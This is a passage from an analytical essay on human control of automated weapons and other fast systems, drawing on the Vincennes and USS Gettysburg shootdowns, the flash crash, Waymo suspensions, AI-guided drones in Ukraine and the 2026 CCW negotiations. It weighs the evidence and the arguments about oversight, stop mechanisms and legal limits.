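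The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably had not decided the outcome, because the aircraft came from a military airfield, flew straight at the ship and did not answer warnings. Crowe still recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft is climbing or descending, and that designers separate crucial information from the rest. A better display might have exposed the error in a second, but it would not have proved that the aircraft was harmless, because an attacker can also climb.

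The crew of another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, made a similar mistake in the Red Sea in December 2024. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing drones and missiles at the ship's carrier group, and the crew mistook two returning F/A-18s for anti-ship missiles. One of the cruiser's missiles destroyed the first aircraft after its crew had ejected, and another passed one or two plane lengths behind the second. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's identification system was faulty, which the people on watch didn't know, and its data link had been failing. Naval investigators still judged that the captain's decision to fire was wrong on the information available. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) adds that the ship had trained too little with the rest of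 the group.

People could have ordered a cease-fire. According to the investigators' timeline in Seck's *Five minutes of chaos*, the ship fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m., and a voice on the radio called, "Stop shooting at us." The carrier group's watch officer gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. Even an order after two minutes would have come too late to prevent either launch, though it would have protected a third aircraft that the crew had targeted but not fired on. The Navy relieved the captain, started 15 training initiatives and spent more than $55 million on fixing faults in Aegis, including identification problems that affected other ships as well.

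It is hard to say from these cases that either the machine or the person is generally the weak point, because the Patriot crews needed to doubt their computer and the Vincennes crew needed to read theirs. In both situations, a supervisor needs a quick way to check a claim against independent evidence, and none of these crews used one.

### Six seconds to defend a ship

Close-in weapons, such as the Dutch-built Goalkeeper and the American Phalanx, both radar-guided guns, are a ship's or base's last defence against missiles. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues 28 air-defence systems of all ranges. In automatic mode, several of the close-in ones reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it.

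Bode and Watts argue that each upgrade since the 1970s has handed a little more of the work to software, leaving operators with little to do except the impossibly difficult job of detecting a rare error within seconds. No government announced this as a standard for human control, but Bode and Watts think armed forces made a nominal human role seem normal by continuing to buy and use such systems. They fear that diplomats negotiating about future weapons will accept the same standard without noticing.

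Bode and Watts would require that an operator understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the machine's choice and to abort. They want a treaty to make these conditions binding. They hold that control at the moment of use matters more than decisions made during development.

One reply is that close-in defence could not work if an operator had to judge each target first. Suppose a ship detects a missile 6 km away, flying at 600 m/s, so that it arrives in ten seconds. A weapon that reacts in six seconds has four seconds left to destroy it. If an operator first takes three seconds to judge, only one second remains, and a second missile close behind would get through. Bode and Watts see something circular in this, because the demand for faster reactions leads to automation that people then can't supervise. But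 here the demand comes from the missile's speed, which the ship's crew did not choose.

The reply is a convincing defence of automatic fire, but Bode and Watts are right that it doesn't show the operator controls each shot. Their conditions, taken literally, seem to rule out automatic mode at six seconds, so a treaty would need either an exception or a different account of control. The better account is probably the one given earlier for the interceptor drone, in which the officer who switches it on exercises control in advance.

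Even a person who has to press the button may have too little time to assess the target. On 8 January 2020, an Iranian crew operating a Tor-M1, a short-range missile system, shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran and killed 176 people. Bode and Watts think the system was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would not have misclassified it. Iranian commanders had warned the crew several times that cruise missiles were coming. The crew tried to get authorisation but could not reach their superiors. They had about ten seconds to interpret the radar, and they fired. A rule to hold fire when superiors cannot be reached would have saved the airliner, but it would also have let a real cruise missile through.

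Bode and Watts relied on public sources for their catalogue, including manufacturers' claims, and they describe the entries as indicative. A system that can fire automatically may seldom do so, and the rules of engagement that govern this are mostly secret. They chose their detailed cases because aircraft were lost, so the cases show how a human role can become meaningless but not how often this happens.

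### Pauses and stop buttons in markets

Trading programs also act faster than people can review, but an exchange can stop them without leaving anyone undefended. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and mostly recovered within half an hour. The two market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the crash in a joint report that September.

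At 2:32 p.m., an investment fund's program began selling 75,000 futures contracts on a share index, worth about $4.1 billion. People had set it to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. That rule relies on high volume being a sign of many buyers, but fast trading programs were passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume without adding lasting buyers. If trading rises from 10,000 to 40,000 contracts a minute in this way, such a program's sales rise from 900 to 3,600 a minute.

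The futures contract lost more than 5% in about four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in it for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers came back, and the price steadied and then rose. Few people could have reconsidered much in five seconds, so the pause probably worked largely by interrupting the programs' reactions to one another. It covered only the futures, and many individual shares kept falling, with some trading for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, but an air-defence crew cannot reverse a mistaken firing.

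A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading when prices move too far. American exchanges already had one for the whole market, but the fall was not deep enough to trigger it. Regulators then introduced five-minute pauses for individual shares. They also lowered the thresholds for the whole market, which now stops for 15 minutes if the main index falls 7%, again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. Trading stops without anyone having to recognise the problem first, and people then have time to telephone each other, look for faulty programs and change their orders.

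Trading pauses can also do harm. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within the week, after it closed the market early on two days. Investors who expect a halt may rush to sell before it comes, which makes the halt more likely. The threshold and the length of the pause therefore need testing as much as any other part of the system.

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, had no such pause for its own orders. Before the market opened on 1 August 2012, its staff installed new software on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that, on the eighth server, activated a function Knight had stopped using years before. When trading began, that server sent orders without registering that earlier ones had been filled. Knight made some four million trades in about 45 minutes and eventually lost more than $460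 million.

According to the SEC's 2013 order against Knight, the firm's systems sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The firm had no adequate procedure for stopping the orders, so its engineers looked for the fault while trading continued. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too and made the problem worse.

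The staff had 45 minutes, far longer than any of the missile crews, but still failed because they were trying to understand the fault before they stopped it. Someone with the authority and means to cut off all orders could have done so in the first few minutes without knowing the cause, as the operator in the earlier example can stop ten drones with one command.

### Suspending a fleet of driverless cars

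Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. When the software can't resolve a situation, such as a blocked lane, the car sends a question with its camera images to remote staff, who answer or suggest a path. The staff do not drive the car. Its software continues to steer and brake, and it can reject the suggestion.

This arrangement works because a car in a city street can usually slow down or wait for an answer. Waiting in a freeway lane is more dangerous. The arrangement also works less well when many cars send requests at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo later said that its cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but that some requested confirmation first. So many requests arrived together that answers came late and stationary cars added to the congestion. The queue of drones in the fan-out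 example has the same cause.

Fortune reported in November 2026 that several Waymo cars had driven into a closed construction zone on a freeway, and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody had been hurt and no car had collided. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but continued its service on city streets.

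No regulator could have corrected the car's path around the patrol cars, but officials and the company could bar the fleet from a whole class of roads within days, while they looked for the fault. That is real control, but it is slow compared with the rate at which the fleet completes rides. Waymo's cars complete half a million rides a week, or more than 200,000 in three days, so a fault that affects every car can recur many times before anybody acts. A suspension suits errors that are rare or mild at first. It would not have saved the crew of the Tornado, though the Air Force's decision to withdraw Patriot's authority to fire was also a suspension and may have protected other aircraft.

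### What accident reports can establish

Investigators are good at finding out how an accident was possible. They can recover a recording, compare it with what witnesses remember, and work out whether a different step would have changed the outcome. The British inquiry concluded that a working identification signal would have prevented the shot at the Tornado, and it listed eight contributory factors. Engineers and commanders can use that list to see where they could intervene. It makes little sense to ask what percentage of the accident each factor caused if correcting any one of several would have saved the aircraft.

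Causes can remain uncertain for years. In 2007, Hawley wrote that Patriot had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) likewise reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre mistook the aircraft for one. In 2017, Hawley wrote instead that the system had tracked something that wasn't there. Better classification of aircraft would help with the first problem but not the second. Five years after the flash crash, American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, and said his fake orders had contributed to it. The regulators' report had not mentioned him.

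Early accounts should be read with particular caution. When three American F-15s were lost over Kuwait in March 2026, the US military first blamed Kuwaiti air defences. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* later cited people familiar with the matter as saying that a Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. If so, the loss should not be counted as a failure of an automatic missile battery. Investigators may also lack evidence or belong to the organisation under investigation. The American team that examined the Vincennes did not have the airliner's flight recorder, and Crowe's review placed the main responsibility on Iran.

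Accident reports can't provide accident rates, because they start with the accidents. In 2003, two of the 11 Patriot engagements by American units (18%) hit friendly aircraft. Even if those 11 were independent trials, the underlying share could plausibly be anywhere between 2% and 52%. Measured against 41,000 coalition sorties rather than engagements, the same two accidents amount to about one in 20,000. The Defense Science Board points out that with some 60 batteries in the area, there may have been millions of opportunities for a battery to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely error could be expected eventually.

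The reports contain even less information about how often supervisors succeed. Suppose the software at one base proposes 100 wrong shots and its crews stop 98 of them, while the software at another base proposes two and the crews stop neither. Investigators would find two accidents at each base, and in every one the supervisor failed to stop the shot. They could tell the bases apart only if someone had recorded every wrong proposal, including those the crews stopped.

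Waymo can calculate a crash rate because it records how far its cars drive. Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, it found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. That figure covers the whole service, so it is weak evidence about closed freeways, which make up a tiny part of the distance. Armed forces could publish similar data for air defence, including the hours spent in automatic mode, the number of friendly aircraft in range and the number of shots that operators stopped. Without such data, Patriot's critics and defenders can both use the same two accidents to support their case.

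## Reports on armed drones in use

Investigators can study recordings from air-defence crews for months, but a small attack drone usually destroys itself, so most of what outsiders know about such drones comes from ministries, manufacturers, soldiers and journalists in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Their accounts broadly agree that both armies have moved part of the pilot's work to a computer on the drone and have begun to test drones whose software also picks the target.

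### Why the pilot's work moved on board

Many of the small attack drones in Ukraine are FPV (first-person view) drones that carry an explosive charge. Pilots fly them like racing drones and steer them into a target. The radio link tends to fail near the end of the flight, when the pilot needs it most, because jammers are often close to the targets they protect.

A jammer drowns out the pilot's commands with radio noise. Each signal weakens with the square of the distance from its transmitter, so the noise quickly becomes stronger relative to the commands as the drone approaches the jammer. Suppose the pilot and the jammer are 10 km apart and transmit at equal power. Halfway between them, the drone receives both signals equally strongly. At 1 km from the jammer, the noise is 81 times as strong as the commands, and at 200 m it is about 2,400 times as strong. Good radios can, within limits,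 pick out a command from much stronger noise. Hills or buildings weaken the pilot's signal further as the drone descends.

Software on a drone can finish the approach to a target without a link to its operator. The Associated Press' *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies* presents jamming as central to the race between the Ukrainian and Russian armies, and describes newer systems that stay locked on a target despite jamming.

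Armies can keep a human pilot despite jamming by using FPV drones that trail an optical cable, which can't be jammed, instead of relying on radio. According to *The age of robotic warfare has arrived*, an opinion piece in Arab News, these drones can hit targets up to 30 km from the front line. The cable adds weight and can snag or break, but while it holds, a person stays in the loop until impact.

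Pilots are also scarce and in danger. RBC-Ukraine reported in 2025 that Russia had formed a unit called Rubicon to find and attack Ukrainian drone operators. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, told the outlet that operators should eventually be able to fly from any Ukrainian city, with autonomy as the next stage. The supply of drones keeps growing. NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible* quotes a Pentagon official who expects Ukraine to make 6 to 7 million small attack drones in 2026, or roughly 17,000 a day. Without guidance software, each one needs a pilot for its whole flight.

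Defenders have little time to respond to incoming drones. Ukraine shoots down some long-range attack drones with small interceptor drones. Suppose an interceptor flies at 70 m/s, the attacker flies at 50 m/s, and the interceptor's camera recognises the attacker at 300 m. If they meet head-on, 2.5 s remain. If the interceptor comes from behind, it gains only 20 m/s on the attacker and 15 s remain. A person who needs three seconds to judge, as assumed earlier, would be too slow in the head-on case but would have 12 s to spare in a chase from behind. A person watching radar could also approve the interception minutes earlier if the radar track is clear enough to rule out a friendly aircraft.

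### Who chose the target

Terminal guidance is on-board software that steers a drone through the last stretch to a target. Usually the pilot sees an object on the video, marks it and hands control to the software, which tracks the object and steers towards it even if the link to the pilot fails.

With this arrangement, a person has approved the particular target but can't veto the strike once the link is lost. If a drone flying at 25 m/s loses its link 500 m from the target, nobody can call it off for the last 20 s, and an ambulance could arrive in that time. Armies have long accepted a similar risk with artillery shells, which can spend 20 s in the air and can't be recalled. The drone adds the risk, described earlier, that its tracking software may switch to a similar object nearby.

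Control changes much more when the software chooses the object.

| Arrangement | What people choose | What the software chooses | Reported example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance | The object | The path to it | Common on both sides |
| Choice at a known site | The site and a type of object | Which object to hit | Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia, 2026 |
| Choice within an area | The area | Whatever it finds there | Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar, 2024 |

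Journalists and manufacturers call all of these "autonomous", and sometimes use the word for remote control too. Arab News describes a Ukrainian brigade's operation as "fully autonomous". The brigade used FPV drones and ground robots to make Russian soldiers surrender, and no Ukrainian soldier took part directly in the assault. But FPV drones normally have human pilots, so "remote" would be the better word.

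The Ukrainian outlet LB.ua reports that a Ukrainian brigade at the front flies the Bumblebee, a drone from a company owned by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. Its software can distinguish a target, lock on and guide the drone to it, with or without a pilot. An inspector who took one apart might not be able to tell whether a pilot had guided it.

### Figures from people with a stake in them

As of August 2026, armies used machine vision at scale only for terminal guidance, after an operator had chosen the target, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. Earlier reports are consistent with this. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* drew on more than a dozen interviews and found no single weapon that could navigate, detect, select and strike without a pilot. Kateryna Bondar, who studies the war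 at the American think tank CSIS, told the journalist Nover that her contacts at the front considered themselves far from "real killer robots". But in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) thinks hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones could plausibly operate on a battlefield within a few years.

Outsiders depend on people who build, buy or promote the drones to report success rates. Bondar's report for CSIS, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, gives estimates with and without on-board guidance. UNITED24 Media, which the Ukrainian state backs, gives figures for interceptors in *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*

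| Claim | Figure | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Russian front-line losses due to drones | About 95% | Ukraine's former defence minister |
| Attacks that succeed without on-board guidance | 10–20% | CSIS |
| Attacks that succeed with on-board guidance | 70–80% | CSIS |
| Interceptions that succeed with AI assistance | Up to 95% | UNITED24 Media |
| Interceptors' share of all aerial kills | Nearly 30% | UNITED24 Media |

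CSIS estimates that a crew needs five to ten unguided drones for each success, but only one or two guided ones. If that is right, terminal guidance may also protect bystanders, because fewer drones miss and explode elsewhere. But crews choose when to use guided drones and may keep them for targets the software handles well. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks. A fair comparison would need similar crews, targets, weather and jamming.

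The 95% success rate for interceptors means little unless we know what counts as an attempt. If crews launch 100 interceptors, 40 get close to an attacker and 38 destroy it, the success rate is 95% of close approaches but 38% of launches. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, Yuriy Myronenko, a deputy defence minister, said that a fully automated interceptor did not exist yet, although some devices had parts of one. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, a drone manufacturer who sells the technology, forecast that thousands could be in place by the end of 2026.

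Decoys make all these figures harder to interpret. Russia sends cheap dummy drones along with armed ones, and both armies place dummy vehicles near the front. Pilots sometimes fall for decoys, but they may notice that a tank has left no tracks in the mud, and they can ask a colleague what was there the day before. Software that recognizes tanks only by their shape can do neither, so if three of every four tank-shaped objects are dummies, drones that choose among them at random waste three quarters of their charges.

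*How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine has changed*, by the Ukrainian outlet Frontliner, reports that Russia first used modules for target recognition and terminal guidance. In June 2025, a Shahed, a long-range attack drone of Iranian design, was found with a camera and an AI module. That October, Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U, a drone that Frontliner describes as selecting targets independently. In 2026, Russia presented the Geran-4, with similar claims. Ukraine has the wreckage and good reason to study it closely, but it also has reason to make Russian weapons sound advanced and lawless.

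Ukraine's practice may be looser than its written rule. UNITED24 Media reports that the defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stage of an interception. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports instead that Ukraine prohibits any use of AI in that stage. That would ban ordinary terminal guidance, so the first version is probably right. It is still unclear what counts as verification, because a pilot who marks a vehicle from 500 m has verified it in one sense, but can't check it again at 50 m without a link. Fedorov, who later became defence minister and has since left that post, said that Ukraine was testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. This appears to conflict with the ban unless the ban exempts tests.

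Russia has said at the UN talks on autonomous weapons that people must keep control of these weapons, but that each state should decide how. Such a rule would prohibit few drones, if any, because each state would set its own standard for control.

### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Meduza lists the evidence that nobody was steering it. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted a radio signal. Molniya drones from these attacks carried cameras but no antennas for a link to an operator. Investigators found Jetson Orin computers inside them, from a family that laboratories also use in research drones. Ukrainian officials said the computer from the Zaporizhzhia strike was unencrypted. It held images of the terrain, which could keep the drone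 on course, and code listing the kinds of object the drone was meant to attack.

According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators sent the drone to a specific gas station and left the final choice of target to software that could reportedly recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded there before reaching the tanks. Bondar called this the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system killed civilians.

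The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody could intervene, but they don't show whether a person or the software chose the target. The code could show that, and so far the public has only the Ukrainian experts' description of it. Reporters from The New York Times photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed that the pictures showed its product, but the article didn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The computer alone is weak evidence that software chose the target, because a weapon can use one just to navigate. Ukrainian intelligence found the same model in a Russian cruise missile.

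Even if every detail is correct, the software's choice of target probably didn't cause these deaths. People had decided to attack a gas station, where civilians were likely to be, and the drone failed at a much simpler task than telling a tank from a car. If it had flown better, it might have killed more people. A pilot with a working link could have called off the attack, but one who had accepted the order would presumably have carried it out. The description in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) fits the last stretch of the flight but obscures the most important decision, which people made before launch.

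### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

The claim about Ukraine's own drones goes further and has much less evidence behind it. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (10 June 2026) cites Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. He said that about two years earlier, Ukrainian forces had sent ten quadcopters towards Russian positions near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in a setting called "Terminator mode". According to his description, which Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) repeats, the drones had no link and sent no video, and "everything it sees will be killed".

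So nobody watched the attack. People later flew piloted drones over the area, found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", and concluded that the ten drones had hit them. That inference is weak, because shells and piloted drones also kill soldiers and destroy trucks on this contested part of the front. Even if it is right, three drones could account for what the observers found, and the other seven may have crashed, missed, found no target, or hit something that nobody noticed.

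UNITED24 Media, which has little reason to play down Ukrainian technology, notes that Kokhanovskyy's statements are still the only evidence. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and Small Wars Journal says it is unlikely to. Yet an AI-generated entry in an OECD database, *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), dated the day after New Scientist's report, calls the test the first "confirmed" case of its kind. Readers who see the story in several places may think it has more than one source.

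Kokhanovskyy supplies drone technology, and the story advertises it. But he also admits to something that the defence ministry's current rules forbid, which might not help him win contracts. Better evidence may still exist. Footage from just before the launch would show whether the truck was intact, and the unit's log might give the time, the area and the software version. Fragments near the truck could match the drones' charges. Russian records might show when and how the soldiers died. An officer who took part and has no product to sell could confirm the account.

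If the account is accurate, people controlled very little beyond where and when the drones attacked. That would not be sufficient even in an area without civilians, because a drone that attacks everything it sees cannot spare any wounded or surrendering soldiers there, whom the law of war protects. One academic who commented on the report concluded that the test must have shown that keeping people in the loop is better militarily. That may be so, but legal worries or secrecy would explain equally well why only one test is known.

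In March 2021, a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with Libya's internationally recognised government had hunted the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020 with piloted drones and autonomous weapons. The autonomous weapons included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter, and were programmed to attack without a data link to the operator, according to the panel. Many newspapers reported this as the first killing by an autonomous drone. The panel did not write that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, and it did not explain how it knew that the drones had attacked without an operator. STM, the manufacturer, later said that the drone cannot attack unless an operator tells it to.

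Independent investigators established that the weapon was in Libya but could not determine what it did on its own. The account of what the weapons did in Ukraine comes from an insider, and nobody outside can check it.

### A thousand targets in a day

Software can also help plan attacks and select targets without controlling a drone. Ukraine uses AI to help plan operations, as Hunder reports in *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, American forces used Maven, a Palantir system that combines intelligence and helps officers select targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

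Accounts conflict over AI's part in that strike. Press reports that cite American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model, Claude. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and said that a human makes the final decision. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

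Several people working at once can review 1,000 targets in 24 hours, even though that is one every 86 seconds. Seven reviewers can keep up if each target gets ten minutes of one person's attention, and 42 can if each gets an hour. A military that can strike 1,000 targets in a day can surely find 42 reviewers, and it can examine many of the targets before the war begins. Review fails at this pace only if commanders assign too few people or if the reviewers are expected to approve the targets.

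More reviewers would not have helped if they had all looked at the same outdated information. Someone who spends an hour studying an image taken before the building became a school will still approve the strike. A recent image might have prevented the strike, just as a glance at the altitude display might have corrected the false report on the Vincennes. The attackers usually have time to get a recent image because a building stays where it is, unlike a missile seconds from a ship. Waiting may lose them the advantage of surprise, so whether they wait depends on the risk they will accept rather than on how fast people can react.

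To learn what AI contributed, investigators would need the target's file and would have to find out who or what first proposed the building, how old the underlying data were, what the software displayed, who approved the strike, and how long that person took. Although "a human makes the final decision" either way, the fault lies partly in the software if Maven presented an outdated database entry as current, and with the reviewers and the people who set their workload if it displayed the date and nobody looked.

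### What reporters can check

Journalists and investigators can use wreckage to identify a drone's computer, notice a missing antenna, and confirm who died and where. But a drone that works properly usually destroys the evidence when it explodes, so the best-preserved drones are those that failed to explode. Small Wars Journal warns that attacks without a data link may also leave no operator log or video, which makes an unlawful attack easier to deny.

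The published videos have the opposite bias. If a unit flies 100 drones, hits with 30 and posts its 20 best clips, every clip shows a hit. Units don't post attacks that a pilot broke off after realising the target was a farmer, so the footage shows almost nothing about how often human judgement changes the outcome.

A lack of reported deaths is also weak evidence. Meduza reports no known deaths from Ukraine's tests in Crimea, but Russia occupies Crimea, and independent reporters can hardly work there. War reporting can show that a type of weapon exists and sometimes how a particular attack happened. Like accident reports, it can't show how often such weapons hit the wrong people, and neither army has published records of all its flights.

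### Whether a country under attack can afford approval

Ukrainian officials defend autonomy as necessary for survival. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, told the Associated Press that Ukraine must decide faster than a larger, better-resourced enemy. In The New York Times' *Enter the killer robots*, Fedorov called autonomous weapons "the new nuclear weapons" and argued that countries which have them will be safe. The argument is roughly that the enemy jams the links and kills the pilots, so a drone that needs approval often fails. A country that insists on approval therefore loses soldiers and ground to an enemy that doesn't, and may lose the war.

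Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the human in the loop is an illusion because operators are under pressure to defer to the machine. Experiments on automation bias partly support this, but people who miss some errors still catch others. That is a reason to give operators better information and more time before removing them from the loop.

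The survival argument is strongest for interceptors, which may have even less time to act than a ship's close-in guns. Their targets have no people aboard, and if the defenders keep friendly aircraft out of the area, a mistake wastes an interceptor and does little other harm. Requiring a person to approve each shot under those conditions could lead to deaths and would protect hardly anyone.

The case for letting the machine choose the target is weaker for attacks on people and vehicles on the ground, because most of the military benefit doesn't depend on it. If a flight takes 15 minutes and choosing the target takes 30 seconds, an army that automates everything except the choice still saves 97% of the pilot's time. The drone needs a link to the pilot only for those 30 seconds, and the pilot can choose before it comes within the jammer's range. Terminal guidance already works this way, and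 the CSIS estimates suggest that it brings most of the improvement in hits.

This reply fails when a jammer cuts the video link before the drone is close enough for a person to recognise the target. If the drone must be within 300 m for a person to recognise a vehicle on the video, and the jammer cuts the link at 1 km, nobody can approve that target from the drone's own pictures. The army then has to use a cable, get the picture from another drone, attack something else, or let software choose. Published figures don't show how often crews face this situation, although supporters of autonomy often write as if it always happens and opponents as if it never does.

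The argument from necessity also has limits that don't depend on the technology. The law of war binds defenders as much as invaders, because otherwise each side would claim an exemption. A military advantage may not last, since the enemy can copy the software, just as both sides have copied each other's drones throughout this war. Small Wars Journal warns that once one army stops requiring human approval, others will feel compelled to automate their defences, and that the programs could then escalate a fight the way trading software worsened the flash crash. Drones that attack whatever they find near a moving front line also endanger Ukraine's own soldiers. The BBC reports that Ukrainian developers are cautious about relying entirely on AI.

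Countries not fighting for survival are also preparing for this kind of war. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone efforts together and aims for it to begin work by 1 October 2027, according to an internal memo that DefenseScoop reported on in December 2026. The United States has time to decide in advance which targets its drones may choose and to test whether they keep to those limits, so it can't use Ukraine's argument that there is no time to ask.

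## Laws and official rules on human control

The law of war, or international humanitarian law (IHL), applies to autonomous weapons as to any other weapon. It requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians, and take precautions. No treaty regulates autonomous weapons specifically, and they are not illegal in themselves, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a research paper for the German parliament.

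IHL requires people to perform these duties but doesn't specify when. An officer might weigh the risk to civilians a second or an hour before a drone strikes. When nobody can review the individual strike, compliance depends on the earlier assessment, so a useful rule has to specify what that assessment covers and how long it stays valid.

### The UN draft of December 2025

Governments negotiate about autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts made up of national delegations worked on "elements" of a possible agreement. Its Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising a draft known as the rolling text.

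The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (version of 18 December 2025) covers weapons that identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures that states should take to ensure it. The right-hand column applies the main measures to the base defended by interceptor drones.

| Measure in the draft | Possible setting at the base |
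|---|---|
| Limit the types of target | Only aircraft without a crew |
| Limit the duration | Ten minutes for each authorisation |
| Limit the area | Within 2 km of the base, but not over the village |
| Limit the number of engagements | At most three |
| Let no system significantly change its mission parameters without a person | The software may not extend its patrol or add helicopters to its targets |
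| Make timely deactivation possible, or build in self-deactivation or self-destruction | A supervisor can switch the drone off, or it shuts down after ten minutes |

Under these draft measures, people would limit what can happen while nobody can intervene. None of the measures requires a person to approve a particular attack, or even to watch it. Even the deactivation measure can work without a radio link, because its "and/or" lets a state rely on a weapon that shuts itself down.

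The limit on engagements matters most when the other limits wouldn't prevent a mistake. If the software mistakes eight returning friendly drones for attackers, the other limits won't protect them, because they are uncrewed and within the permitted area and time. But the software can hit at most three of them.

The draft also prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. Other clauses call for legal reviews, realistic testing, training and measures against automation bias. The text gives no figures, so "timely" deactivation could mean one second or one hour.

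### What changed in the final session

The Group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21, compares the published report with a June draft and finds that many safeguards were removed. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) summarises similar findings by The Washington Post. Meeting transcripts confirm some of the changes.

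| Earlier clause | Adopted report | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" | UN transcripts |
| No manufacture, purchase or transfer of weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Deleted | The Chair's statement |
| No use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Deleted | Hankyoreh 21 |
| Limit on the number of engagements | Deleted | Hankyoreh 21 |
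| Legal review of significant modifications | Deleted | Hankyoreh 21 |
| Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable operation (added in 2026) | Deleted | Hankyoreh 21, and Yu for the first two |
| Regard for ethical considerations | Deleted | Yu |
| No significant change of mission parameters without a person | Accounts conflict | Hankyoreh 21 and a UN transcript |
| Limits on target types, duration and area, and timely deactivation | Probably kept in some form | The Chair's summary |

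The last row is the least certain. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that In den Bosch, presenting the report a week later, said it still specified how people exercise control and judgement and which measures this involves. That description would fit poorly if the report had no such limits. Hankyoreh 21 also singles out the number of engagements as the limit that states removed.

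Hankyoreh 21 lists the clause on mission parameters among the deletions. But a few hours before the Group adopted the report, Türkiye said it understood paragraph 36(d) to still allow "autonomous functions performed within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", according to a United Nations transcript. Türkiye probably would not have said this if the clause had already been deleted. Delegations may have removed it that evening, or weakened it so much that the Korean reporter counted it as deleted.

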